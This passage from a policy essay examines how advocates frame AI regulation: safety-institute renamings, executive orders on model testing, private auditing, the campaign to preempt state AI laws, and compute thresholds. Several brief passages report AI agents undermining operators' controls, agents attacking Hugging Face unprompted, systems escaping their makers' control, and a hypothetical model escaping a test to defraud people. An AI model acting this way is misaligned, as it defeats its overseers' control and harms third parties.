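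A year later, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, was narrower. Under it, developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order provides for classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, while NIST is only consulted. The order also states that it creates no mandatory licensing.

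The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness. The original draft had given the government 90 days.

CAISI got its third name when Trump told federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reports that the aim was to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. The order applied to the whole executive branch, so the new name does not indicate what the centre tests.

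The following month, CAISI worked with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency on ten voluntary practices for developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices return to a problem close to loss of control, AI agents that act without instructions and undermine the controls their operators have set.

| Official text | Problems named | Notably absent |
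|---|---|---|
| UK founding document, November 2023 | Misuse, social harms including bias, weak safeguards, loss of control | None of the problems in the later texts, at least in broad terms |
| UK renaming, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse; risks from the models themselves in Kyle's later statement | Bias, which the government expressly excluded |
| US renaming, June 2025 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, adversaries' AI, foreign regulation | Bias, loss of control |
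| US order, June 2026 | Cyberattacks, theft of American technology | Biological and chemical weapons |
| US guidance, October 2026 | AI agents that undermine their operators' controls | Bias, weapons |

### What carried on underneath

British testing predates the AI Safety Institute, which took over the research and evaluations of an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on (Government Business, *UK launches AI Safety Institute*). He was still chair in February 2025, when he said that the focus had been on security "from the start". Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", although the new criminal misuse team was a change.

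In the United States, CAISI remained inside NIST and continued to arrange voluntary tests with developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the government set up this testing process under Biden. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the renamed centre would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities, with more attention to AI's commercial potential.

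People disagreed about how much this continuity mattered. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming marked a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Both could be right, because MacKenzie was writing about the centre's work and Carvao about the government's reasons for wanting it.

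On the persistence test, the remedy outlasted several changes in the stated problem. Kingdon's transit supporters also kept their remedy, but they moved on to a new problem each time. Officials here mostly shortened or rearranged an existing list of reasons for testing. Cyberattacks were on that list in both countries from 2023 and were still a reason for testing in June 2026. Such changes are weaker evidence of problem shopping than a completely new reason would be.

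The American centre may not continue much longer in its present state. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

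Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks the administration is using national security language to justify secrecy and executive discretion, and that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, the choice of problem has had a practical effect even where the tests stayed the same, because outsiders cannot learn much from a classified result.

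### One test, several problems

The innocent explanation is that a single test can be useful to people with different worries. Suppose testers check whether a model can break into a copy of a company's network. The result interests a police officer who investigates fraud, an intelligence officer who follows foreign hackers, and a researcher who fears that a model will escape from its developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used the same kind of skill with no criminal directing them. A minister can change the official reason for such a test without redesigning it.

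This works less well for bias. To find out whether a model discriminates between job applicants, testers might send it pairs of identical applications under different names and compare its answers. They couldn't learn this from the network test. "Testing" covers many separate procedures, so a government that stops testing for bias will learn less about it even if it keeps all its staff.

The June 2026 order fits its stated problem better than its narrowness might suggest. If a new model is good at finding flaws in software, the government could use its month of early access to look for flaws in its own systems. The order also lets it help choose the trusted partners that receive the model next, so operators of critical infrastructure may be able to repair some flaws before criminals have the model. A few weeks' warning is much less useful against a new pathogen, because no vaccine would be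 ready in time. An official who started with early access as the remedy would probably choose cyberattacks as the problem, but one who started with cyberattacks and wanted a quick defence would probably arrive at the same policy.

The timing favours the second possibility. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, attributes the order to the emergence of more capable frontier models. It calls the order a marked departure for an administration that revoked Biden's AI order on its first day. New evidence seems to have persuaded officials who were not previously attached to the remedy.

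For a test to reduce harm, somebody also has to act on the result. The British institute said at the outset that it would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for decisions about release, and the American order bars its framework from becoming a compulsory check. Testing under these arrangements can still warn a company or help a legislator write a better law.

The warnings may also be incomplete. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way of testing them. If an agent books a flight, the usual method checks only whether the booking is correct, so a serious mistake along the way can go unnoticed.

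### Whether outside advocates changed their reasons

Ministers and presidents chose the new names, so the renamings cannot show what campaigners were thinking. Advocates of testing may still have adapted their arguments after Trump's victory in November 2024 by talking less about safety and more about national security and competition with China.

OpenAI did change its emphasis in roughly this way between 2023 and 2025, but by then it was asking for voluntary arrangements and relief from state laws. Its record is therefore a poor guide to groups that wanted stronger oversight.

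Americans for Responsible Innovation is a closer match. In its June 2025 response to the renaming, MacKenzie linked the centre's survival to bipartisan support for "maintaining U.S. leadership in AI". That argument would have appealed to the new administration, but a group seeking support from both parties might have written the same sentence a year earlier. Only the organisation's statements from before the election could show whether it had changed its argument.

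AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, used a security argument to criticise the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. It objected to the British institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, partly because, it said, frontier models have weaknesses that could threaten national security. AI Now cited its own earlier research on the subject, so its argument predated the renaming.

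The next change of power produced another example. Two days after the midterm elections of November 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that Chamber of Progress hoped for more attention to consumer protection once Democrats took the majority in January. The coalition was clearly addressing the incoming majority, but that doesn't establish whether it had also changed its mind about which risks matter.

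These statements suggest that advocates tailor their language to the people in power, as lobbyists generally do. They don't show that groups campaigning for testing replaced one reason with another after 2024.

### Private auditors

Some proposals would give the job of checking developers to private bodies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes a scheme that developers could join voluntarily. Dean Ball was then a fellow at the Mercatus Center and Fathom, among other organisations, and later joined OpenAI. His scheme would work roughly as follows:

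1. The government authorises several private bodies and oversees them.
2. A developer chooses one of these bodies, which checks whether the developer meets a heightened standard of care.
3. A certified developer receives protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

Ball compares AI to electricity. A power company may be liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a burglar uses an electric drill. Developers would likewise remain liable for their own failures. More than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, he published the example of an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding people.

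Unusually, he says openly that his remedy is "not a solution to any discrete problem" but a structure for dealing with problems as they arise. Its main purpose would be to prevent physical harm and property loss, though legislators could add algorithmic bias if they also protected developers from the corresponding civil rights claims. In his acknowledgements, he thanks people who helped him find opportunities for "policy entrepreneurship".

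But Ball, unlike most of the advocates in the earlier cases, compares his remedy at length with its rivals. He considers rules on how people use AI, a central government regulator, controls on computer chips, and ordinary liability. He objects that under liability, victims receive only about half of the money that American courts award, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs, while a federal scheme for vaccine injuries delivers an estimated 85%. He concedes that tort law has a vital role elsewhere in the economy. Readers who prefer a different remedy can at least see which arguments they have to answer.

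The scheme relies on the threat of lawsuits over misuse to make developers join, then removes that threat for those that do. Suppose certification would cost $20 million. A developer that expects to lose $50 million a year to such lawsuits will join, but one that expects to lose only $5 million will stay out, however dangerous its models are. People harmed by a certified developer's customers can sue only the customers, so the private body has to prevent at least as much harm as the fear of lawsuits would have. Because developers choose who certifies them, these bodies also have a reason to be lenient. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it.

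In 2025, California legislators introduced two bills on outside checks on AI. SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models have a defence in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It addressed unreliable auditing, which is a problem whether an audit checks a model for bias or for the ability to help make bioweapons.

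On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes outside auditing. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, notes that they signed it on the same day as that order. An earlier Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, says the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, and the administration has not said how it will check whether companies comply.

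Ball was mainly concerned with misuse by customers, while the accord responded to systems that had slipped out of their developers' control. Outside checks could help with both, but auditors would have to look for different things. For misuse, an auditor might check whether the company notices suspicious customer requests. For loss of control, the auditor would need to inspect the company's own test environments, where a model can cause trouble before any customer has used it.

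### Whether the testers form an instrument constituency

In some ways, the people who test and audit AI models resemble the instrument constituency behind private pensions. They include officials, researchers, evaluation firms and policy specialists, and share methods that few other people understand. Their supporters want testing for reasons that range from preventing bioweapons to promoting American leadership. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the federal centre more money and support, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have promoted independent evaluation firms. If a law required audits, some of these firms would depend on it for their income.

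The network's members are less united than the pension experts were. Public testers and private auditors are partly competitors, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asks what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Some members also point out the weaknesses of evaluations. The British institute's founding document warned of possible "fundamental limitations" in what evaluations can show about risk, and the institute now develops and tests ways of reducing risks as well as measuring them. Kapoor, who criticizes current methods, also works in the field.

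A constituency seems most likely to grow around private auditing, because auditors can sell a certificate that protects a company from lawsuits. One sign of such a constituency would be auditors who recommend audits for problems that an audit cannot detect or reduce, such as unemployment. Another would be evaluators who find a dangerous model and recommend only further evaluation.

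## The campaign to override state AI laws in the United States

Advocates of less regulation can become attached to a remedy too. Since 2025 many of them have wanted federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can override every state law on a subject or only those weaker than its own. Until it does so, each state can set its own rules for AI.

### From a ten-year ban to a three-year freeze

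In mid-2025 Republican senators tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. Supporters said states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills that year and that these would hobble innovation. The National Association of Attorneys General and about 140 other organisations opposed the moratorium (Poynter, 2025). The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

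Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so the order put pressure on states instead. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the department judged "onerous". It also directed Trump's advisers to draft a bill for Congress, which was not to override state rules on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI.

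The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in March. It is a list of nonbinding recommendations, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains.

In June two members of the House, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but would let them regulate how people use AI. In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety plans and undergo outside audits, among other federal duties. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and introduced its safety rules in July as the FRONTIER Act.

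Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

| Attempt | Effect on state laws | Problems named | New duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, mid-2025 | Ten-year ban | Over 1,000 state bills, lost innovation | None |
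| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money | Patchwork of state laws, burdens on start-ups, "ideological bias" in models, state rules that reach across borders, a race with adversaries | None, though it asks Congress for a national standard |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Congress should override laws that impose "undue burdens" | Patchwork and the AI race; also child safety, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and training | Recommendations only |
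| House draft and FRONTIER Act, June and July 2026 | Three-year freeze on rules about building models | Patchwork, catastrophic risk, American leadership | Safety plans, audits, incident reports |

In the March framework, the White House added popular measures to a package that included preemption. The framework looks like problem surfing because it opens with the protection of children, which the December order had mentioned only briefly, but the White House did not claim that overriding state laws would protect children. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supports a national approach, told the Associated Press that the framework read like "an attempt to build a larger tent" (Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026)). Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative, complained in the same report that it avoided holding AI companies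 accountable "under the guise of protecting children, communities, and creators". Offering one measure to win votes for another is ordinary bargaining, and legislators can see what they are trading.

### Counting bills and counting laws

The patchwork of state laws is the one problem that supporters of an override have cited throughout the campaign, and it can be checked against numbers. Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, spoke of 50 states going in 50 directions and cited 1,200 AI bills. But most bills never become law, and many of those that pass have little to do with AI companies.

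| Counted for 2025 | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills introduced | 1,208 | MultiState, a legislative tracking service |
| Bills aimed at the private sector | 589 | National Conference of State Legislatures |
| AI-related bills enacted | 144 | MultiState |
| Enacted laws that directly regulate AI companies | 26 | Hayden, from an earlier MultiState count |
| States that enacted safety laws for frontier developers | 2 | New York University's Center on Technology Policy |

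The MultiState totals come from *2025 State of State AI Policy*, and the private-sector figure comes from IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Trackers define an AI law differently. The New York University centre whose director wrote Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 159 AI laws for the same year in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. The earlier MultiState count that Hayden used had 1,136 bills and 136 laws. About one in 44 of those bills became a law that directly regulated AI companies.

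Counting bills introduced instead of laws enacted also exaggerates the growth in state AI legislation. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of bills introduced rose by 91%, from 634 to 1,208, while the number enacted rose by 45%, from 99 to 144.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the claim about 1,000 bills during the moratorium debate. In *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*, he estimated that 40% of the bills were not really about AI and that 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on developers, which leaves about 60 of every 1,000. He also estimated that 80% of state bills fail, so about 12 of those 60 would become law if they passed at the average rate. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) pointed out that Dean Ball, who supported preemption and was working in the White House's science office, also said that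 only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation.

Hayden found 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025, of which 33, in 12 states, specifically regulated companies that develop or deploy AI. Many of the others funded university courses, set up study committees or banned sexual deepfakes. Hayden also argues that the laws reveal a consensus among Americans, but this is harder to establish because, as he concedes, lobbying also affects which bills pass.

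A count of state AI laws is an imperfect measure of their effect on companies. One strict law in California can affect a company more than twenty mild ones elsewhere, because few companies can afford to leave the Californian market. The count also doesn't show how many laws states will pass next year. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, puts the number of bills introduced in 2026 at more than 1,500. States had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, slightly fewer than by the same date in 2025. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, argued in May that preemption becomes harder the longer Congress waits. Advocates can reasonably try to prevent a patchwork before it exists, but they should then describe the patchwork as a forecast.

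### When different rules become a burden

The best argument for preemption is that companies sell a model or an app in every state at once. Engine says the main problem for start-ups is inconsistency, since a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. National markets often have national rules. A drug company, for example, does not need 50 approvals for one pill. The democratic argument is that if California's law in practice decides how a company builds its model for everybody, people in Ohio live with a rule made by legislators they cannot vote for. Ball and the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein worried that one state's view of acceptable risk might not represent the country's.

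Some Democrats share part of this concern. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado asked the state legislature to rework its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination and said he would prefer a federal framework.

State rules burden companies more when they conflict than when they merely differ. New York's law gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. If another state allowed ten days, a company could satisfy both laws by reporting within 72 hours. But if one state required a chatbot company to check its users' identity documents and another forbade it to collect them, no single product could satisfy both.

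Technical definitions could cause a subtler conflict. Some proposed laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether that total should include the computing used to create artificial training data or to redo part of a failed training run. Two states with the same threshold could answer differently, so a model might be covered in only one of them.

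Suppose a start-up spends $50,000 on complying with its first state AI law. If eleven other states copy that law with small changes, and adapting to each version costs $5,000, the total is $105,000. If each of the twelve laws instead requires separate work costing $50,000, the total is $600,000. A single national law would save the company $55,000 in the first case and $550,000 in the second, even though both involve twelve state laws. No reliable measurement of the real cost appears to exist, which is a serious gap in the case for preemption after more than a year of campaigning.

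The state laws so far resemble each other more than they conflict. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib predicted that states might follow the first one to pass a good law on catastrophic risk. California and New York passed similar frontier AI laws that year, and in 2026 Illinois legislators passed one that adds a yearly outside audit.

The differences are greater for companion chatbots, which were the busiest area of state AI regulation in 2026. States enacted 14 laws on them in six months. Most build on earlier laws in California and New York, but Republican-backed bills tend to have stronger rules on age checks and parental control. Many of these laws concern child safety, which the December order excluded from the White House's proposal. The proposal would therefore have left in place many of the laws in the fastest-growing part of the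 patchwork.

Supporters of a single national AI rule may want different things. Those who mainly want uniformity should be willing to accept a strict national law, such as New York's law extended to every state, while those who mainly want less regulation would refuse it. The White House is fairly open about wanting both uniformity and less regulation, since it asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

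### Competition with China

According to the December order, the United States is in a race with its adversaries for supremacy in AI, and its companies must be free from "cumbersome regulation" to win. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* describes a growing "AI Cold War". Such a race is a reason to override state laws only if those laws slow leading American developers enough for Chinese ones to gain on them.

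The frontier laws in California and New York require developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that producing a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Even if complying cost $10 million a year, that would be 1% of a $1 billion budget. A delayed release would do more damage. Hayden says New York's law forbids releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This rule could delay a dangerous model but would seldom affect an ordinary one. Laws on political deepfakes or on chatbots that pose as nurses have even less to do with the race.

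The US government can also slow Chinese developers much more directly, by withholding the American chips they want. In December 2025, the same month as the executive order, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

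A government whose main worry was China's progress would probably have been more cautious about selling chips to Chinese companies than about a reporting deadline in New York law. Defenders of the sales can argue, perhaps rightly, that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American technology if they can buy it. Members of both parties in Congress now want to restrict the sales through the annual defence bill, which they could do without overriding any state law.

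### Small firms and biased models

Small firms would gain less from preemption than the order implies, at least for safety laws on frontier models. Salib points out that New York's bill, like California's vetoed SB 1047, applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training, which few start-ups do.

Start-ups are more likely to build products on somebody else's model, which makes them more likely to face state rules on how people use AI. The House draft would leave those rules in place. A company that sells a hiring tool in twelve states would still have to read twelve sets of employment rules, while the developer of the underlying model would be free of state rules on building it. The draft could help a small company that trains its own models, because it would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data (Saxena (2026),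 in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The 2025 moratorium was broader and might have saved start-ups more, but it offered no federal standard. Salib argued that it would leave the country with no law against AI catastrophes, possibly for a decade, and doubted that Congress would pass one soon. A bipartisan bill appeared about a year later, but neither chamber had passed it by December 2026.

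The complaint about bias mostly concerns one law. According to the December order, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently. Colorado postponed enforcement until June 2026, and its legislators then greatly narrowed the law. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of such broad protections across the states that year. Supporters of preemption did not reduce their demands in response. They could argue that the threat of preemption helped cause the retreat, and Babwah Brennen thinks federal pressure may have influenced what states passed.

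Several narrower remedies deal with one of these problems at a time:

- Laws could apply only to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. This would spare small firms and avoid most arguments about how to measure a model.
- States could let a company fix a violation before they punish it. Texas and Utah have laws with a defence of this kind.
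- Congress could override only state rules that force a model to give false answers. The December order already asked the Federal Trade Commission for a statement on such rules.
- States could agree on common definitions and deadlines, though nothing would stop one of them from changing its mind.

None of these would give a company the certainty of one national law. Trahan's rewrite would not either, because states could still go beyond the federal minimum in different ways.

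### The tests applied to the White House and the House sponsors

| Test | White House | Obernolte and Trahan |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Preference for light regulation came before most of the laws it objects to | Patchwork and catastrophic risk both named from the start |
| Persistence | Kept the remedy after the 99–1 defeat and Colorado's retreat | Too early to say; the two now differ over the terms |
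| Fit | Good for conflicting rules, partial for start-ups, weak for China | Good for frontier developers, weak for firms that use their models |
| Rival remedies | Exempts some state laws, but loosened chip exports | Pair preemption with federal duties |
| Contrary evidence | Poor | Open |
| Disclosure | Open about wanting light rules | Reasons stated in their summary of the bill |

The White House does worst at handling contrary evidence. Its order required the Commerce Department to publish a notice describing how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape" threatens the federal broadband programme, but did not require officials to find out whether it does. The order allowed the department to list state laws that encourage innovation, but did not require it to.

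Obernolte and Trahan have a stronger case, mainly because their remedy changed. A three-year freeze with duties for developers is a much smaller request than a ten-year ban with none, and it gives Congress a date to check whether the freeze worked. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) records their reasons for the FRONTIER Act, which include protecting Americans from catastrophic risk and avoiding a patchwork of state laws.

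### What the election adverts said

Both sides of the dispute also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. One, Leading the Future, raised more than $125 million in 2025 from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It told Fox News that it backed candidates who "understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI" (*AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). Its main opponent, Public First Action, wants more government oversight of AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

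The adverts gave little sign that the dispute was about AI. One told voters in Utah that Trump had said Celeste Maloy, a Republican representative, would never let them down. Another praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), which quotes both, describes the two networks' wording as very generic. These are only two examples, and other adverts may have discussed AI.

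Politicians were better informed than voters. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had backed AI regulation. He lost his congressional primary in June. The network also supported Obernolte, whom it called one of its "proven legislative champions", in a primary held two days before he released his draft (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026)). This support is a reason to read the draft carefully, but the network was choosing people who already agreed with it.

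Both networks left their AI policy out of these adverts rather than claiming that it would lower drug prices, so this was not quite problem shopping. Both would pass the disclosure test on their public statements of purpose but fail it on adverts like these. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Public First's network also received millions of dollars from donors it does not name, and that Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can pay for adverts without naming its donors. Someone who voted for Maloy because Trump liked her expressed no view on state AI laws, so neither network can treat its victories as public support for its policy.

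Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid the subject of AI, since polls found the public wary of it. Public First had the more popular position and less to hide, but HR NEWS notes that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. By The Intercept's figures, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They then largely withdrew from the general election, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). In exit polls that November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*).

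## What happens to the rules that result

The problem that advocates use to promote a law often affects what the law covers. Legislators who worry about deepfakes will write a definition of deepfakes, while those who worry about catastrophes may set a threshold that only the largest models meet. If advocates chose the problem mainly for its popularity, the law may work well against that problem and do little about the one that originally worried them.

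Advocates who fear human extinction have a reason to make that choice. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation on AI, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaigner could take this as advice to talk about jobs. Legislators who believed her might then fund retraining, which wouldn't slow the development of dangerous models.

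### Remedies that miss the harm

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) call a rule a "regulatory mismatch" if it is unlikely to reduce the harm it is meant to address. They complain that people who call for AI regulation can be "wildly imprecise" about which harms they mean.

Different harms can require opposite policies. Someone who fears a catastrophe may want the government to restrict access to the computing power that advanced AI needs, while someone who fears that a few companies will control AI may want it to subsidise computing power for newcomers. A bill that its sponsors present as an answer to both fears will probably disappoint one group. Similarly, a tax on AI computing would reduce some pollution, but someone who cares about the climate has little reason to prefer it to a tax on all carbon emissions.

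Guha and colleagues examined four tools that AI advocates often propose:

| Tool | What developers or users of AI must do | How it can miss the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Give the public information about a system | Developers may be unable to explain a model's answers or predict its effects |
| Registration | Give a regulator information about a system | The criteria for registering may not track risk |
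| Licensing | Meet set conditions before developing or releasing a system | One standard may not suit a model with many uses |
| Auditing | Let an auditor check the system against rules or standards | Auditors may lack agreed criteria or independence |

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief on the same research, adds that a badly designed licence could make the public less safe by impeding useful safety research.

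Sometimes a rule fits its stated problem but conflicts with another aim. An agency needs to know people's race to find out whether a public service treats racial groups equally, but American privacy law requires agencies to collect as little personal information as they can. Guha and colleagues report that 21 of 25 federal agencies cited problems with data as an obstacle to assessing fairness. A bill "for privacy and fairness" may attract supporters of both, but someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

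The bioweapons argument for restricting language models also illustrates the risk of mismatch. Guha and colleagues judged a chatbot's advice on creating a pandemic, as reported by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to be substantially similar to what a reader could find on Wikipedia. If a model adds little to what an encyclopaedia already provides, controls on laboratories and raw materials might prevent more attacks than controls on models. However, the comparison is several years old and is weak evidence about current models.

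During the alarm over synthetic biology in 2010, some people wanted to restrict scientific knowledge to stop amateurs from making pathogens. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. The case is a useful warning about exaggerated fears, but it doesn't show that later fears are exaggerated too.

None of this establishes that problem shopping causes mismatches. Haste or ignorance of the technology could produce the same bad rule, and Guha and colleagues deliberately leave out the politics of getting a law passed. To find the cause, a researcher could compare similar laws whose supporters had and had not switched problems.

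### Why computing power is an awkward threshold

Several AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, meaning basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would take nearly four months to reach it.

This kind of threshold suits people who fear the next generation of very large models. Regulators can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and only a few companies are likely to reach the threshold. But Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no research showed that models above 10^26 operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters mostly defended the number as a rough way to identify the models that would come after GPT-4.

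The weakness of the training-compute threshold became clearer in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Such models also do better when they spend more computing time on a question, and a count of training operations doesn't include that time.

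A fixed threshold can also cover too much. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. In six years, the same run will cost $12.5 million, and the law may apply to universities and medium-sized companies. Legislators could limit the law to runs that also cost at least $100 million. After six years, it would then cover only runs of at least 8 × 10^26 operations, but it would still miss a small model that had become dangerous.

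Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a stranger case, in which a model above the threshold helps invent a more efficient design and the developer uses that design to train an equally capable model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the rules cover the second model, and how much human researchers must have contributed to the design for that model to be exempt.

These objections don't make computing thresholds useless. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on imperfect proxies, and they know of no better property of a model to use. Their own proposal, to regulate companies that spend heavily on AI, would cover a small but capable model from a large developer but miss a dangerous model from a small developer.

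### Rules that fall with a government

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required companies training the largest models, as defined by the 10^26 threshold, to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he told officials to review the measures taken under the order and to suspend or undo those that conflicted with his own policy.

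The order's eight principles covered workers, civil rights, privacy and competition as well as safety, which the new administration cared less about. This breadth did not protect the order. Another president could cancel it because it was an executive order and not a law passed by Congress.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes how some of the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI survived while others were dropped. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to tell people when AI was involved, let them opt out, and provide human review and appeals. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but no longer required agencies to give notice or let people opt out. Agencies still had to keep inventories of their AI systems, as they had since December 2020.

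The inventories may have survived because they were inexpensive and uncontroversial. They also began under Trump's first administration, and Congress later wrote them into law. Since any of these facts could explain why the inventories survived, their survival is weak evidence of whether their stated problem mattered.

Federal testing of AI models also continued, under new names and with more emphasis on cyberattacks. A rule may last longer if its supporters can find a new reason for it after a change of government, which would be awkward for critics of problem surfing. But the testing was also voluntary, so companies had less reason to fight it.

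Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that protections in statutes take longer to create than those in executive policies but are more durable. Their comparison is useful, but legislators can also delay or replace statutes. The European Union postponed some duties in its AI Act until December 2027, and Colorado replaced its AI law in 2026.

### When one tool crowds out others

An established remedy can also leave less money and attention for its rivals. *Instrument constituencies in the policy process* (Piross, 2024) reviews 17 case studies of networks united by a policy tool, and several describe this effect.

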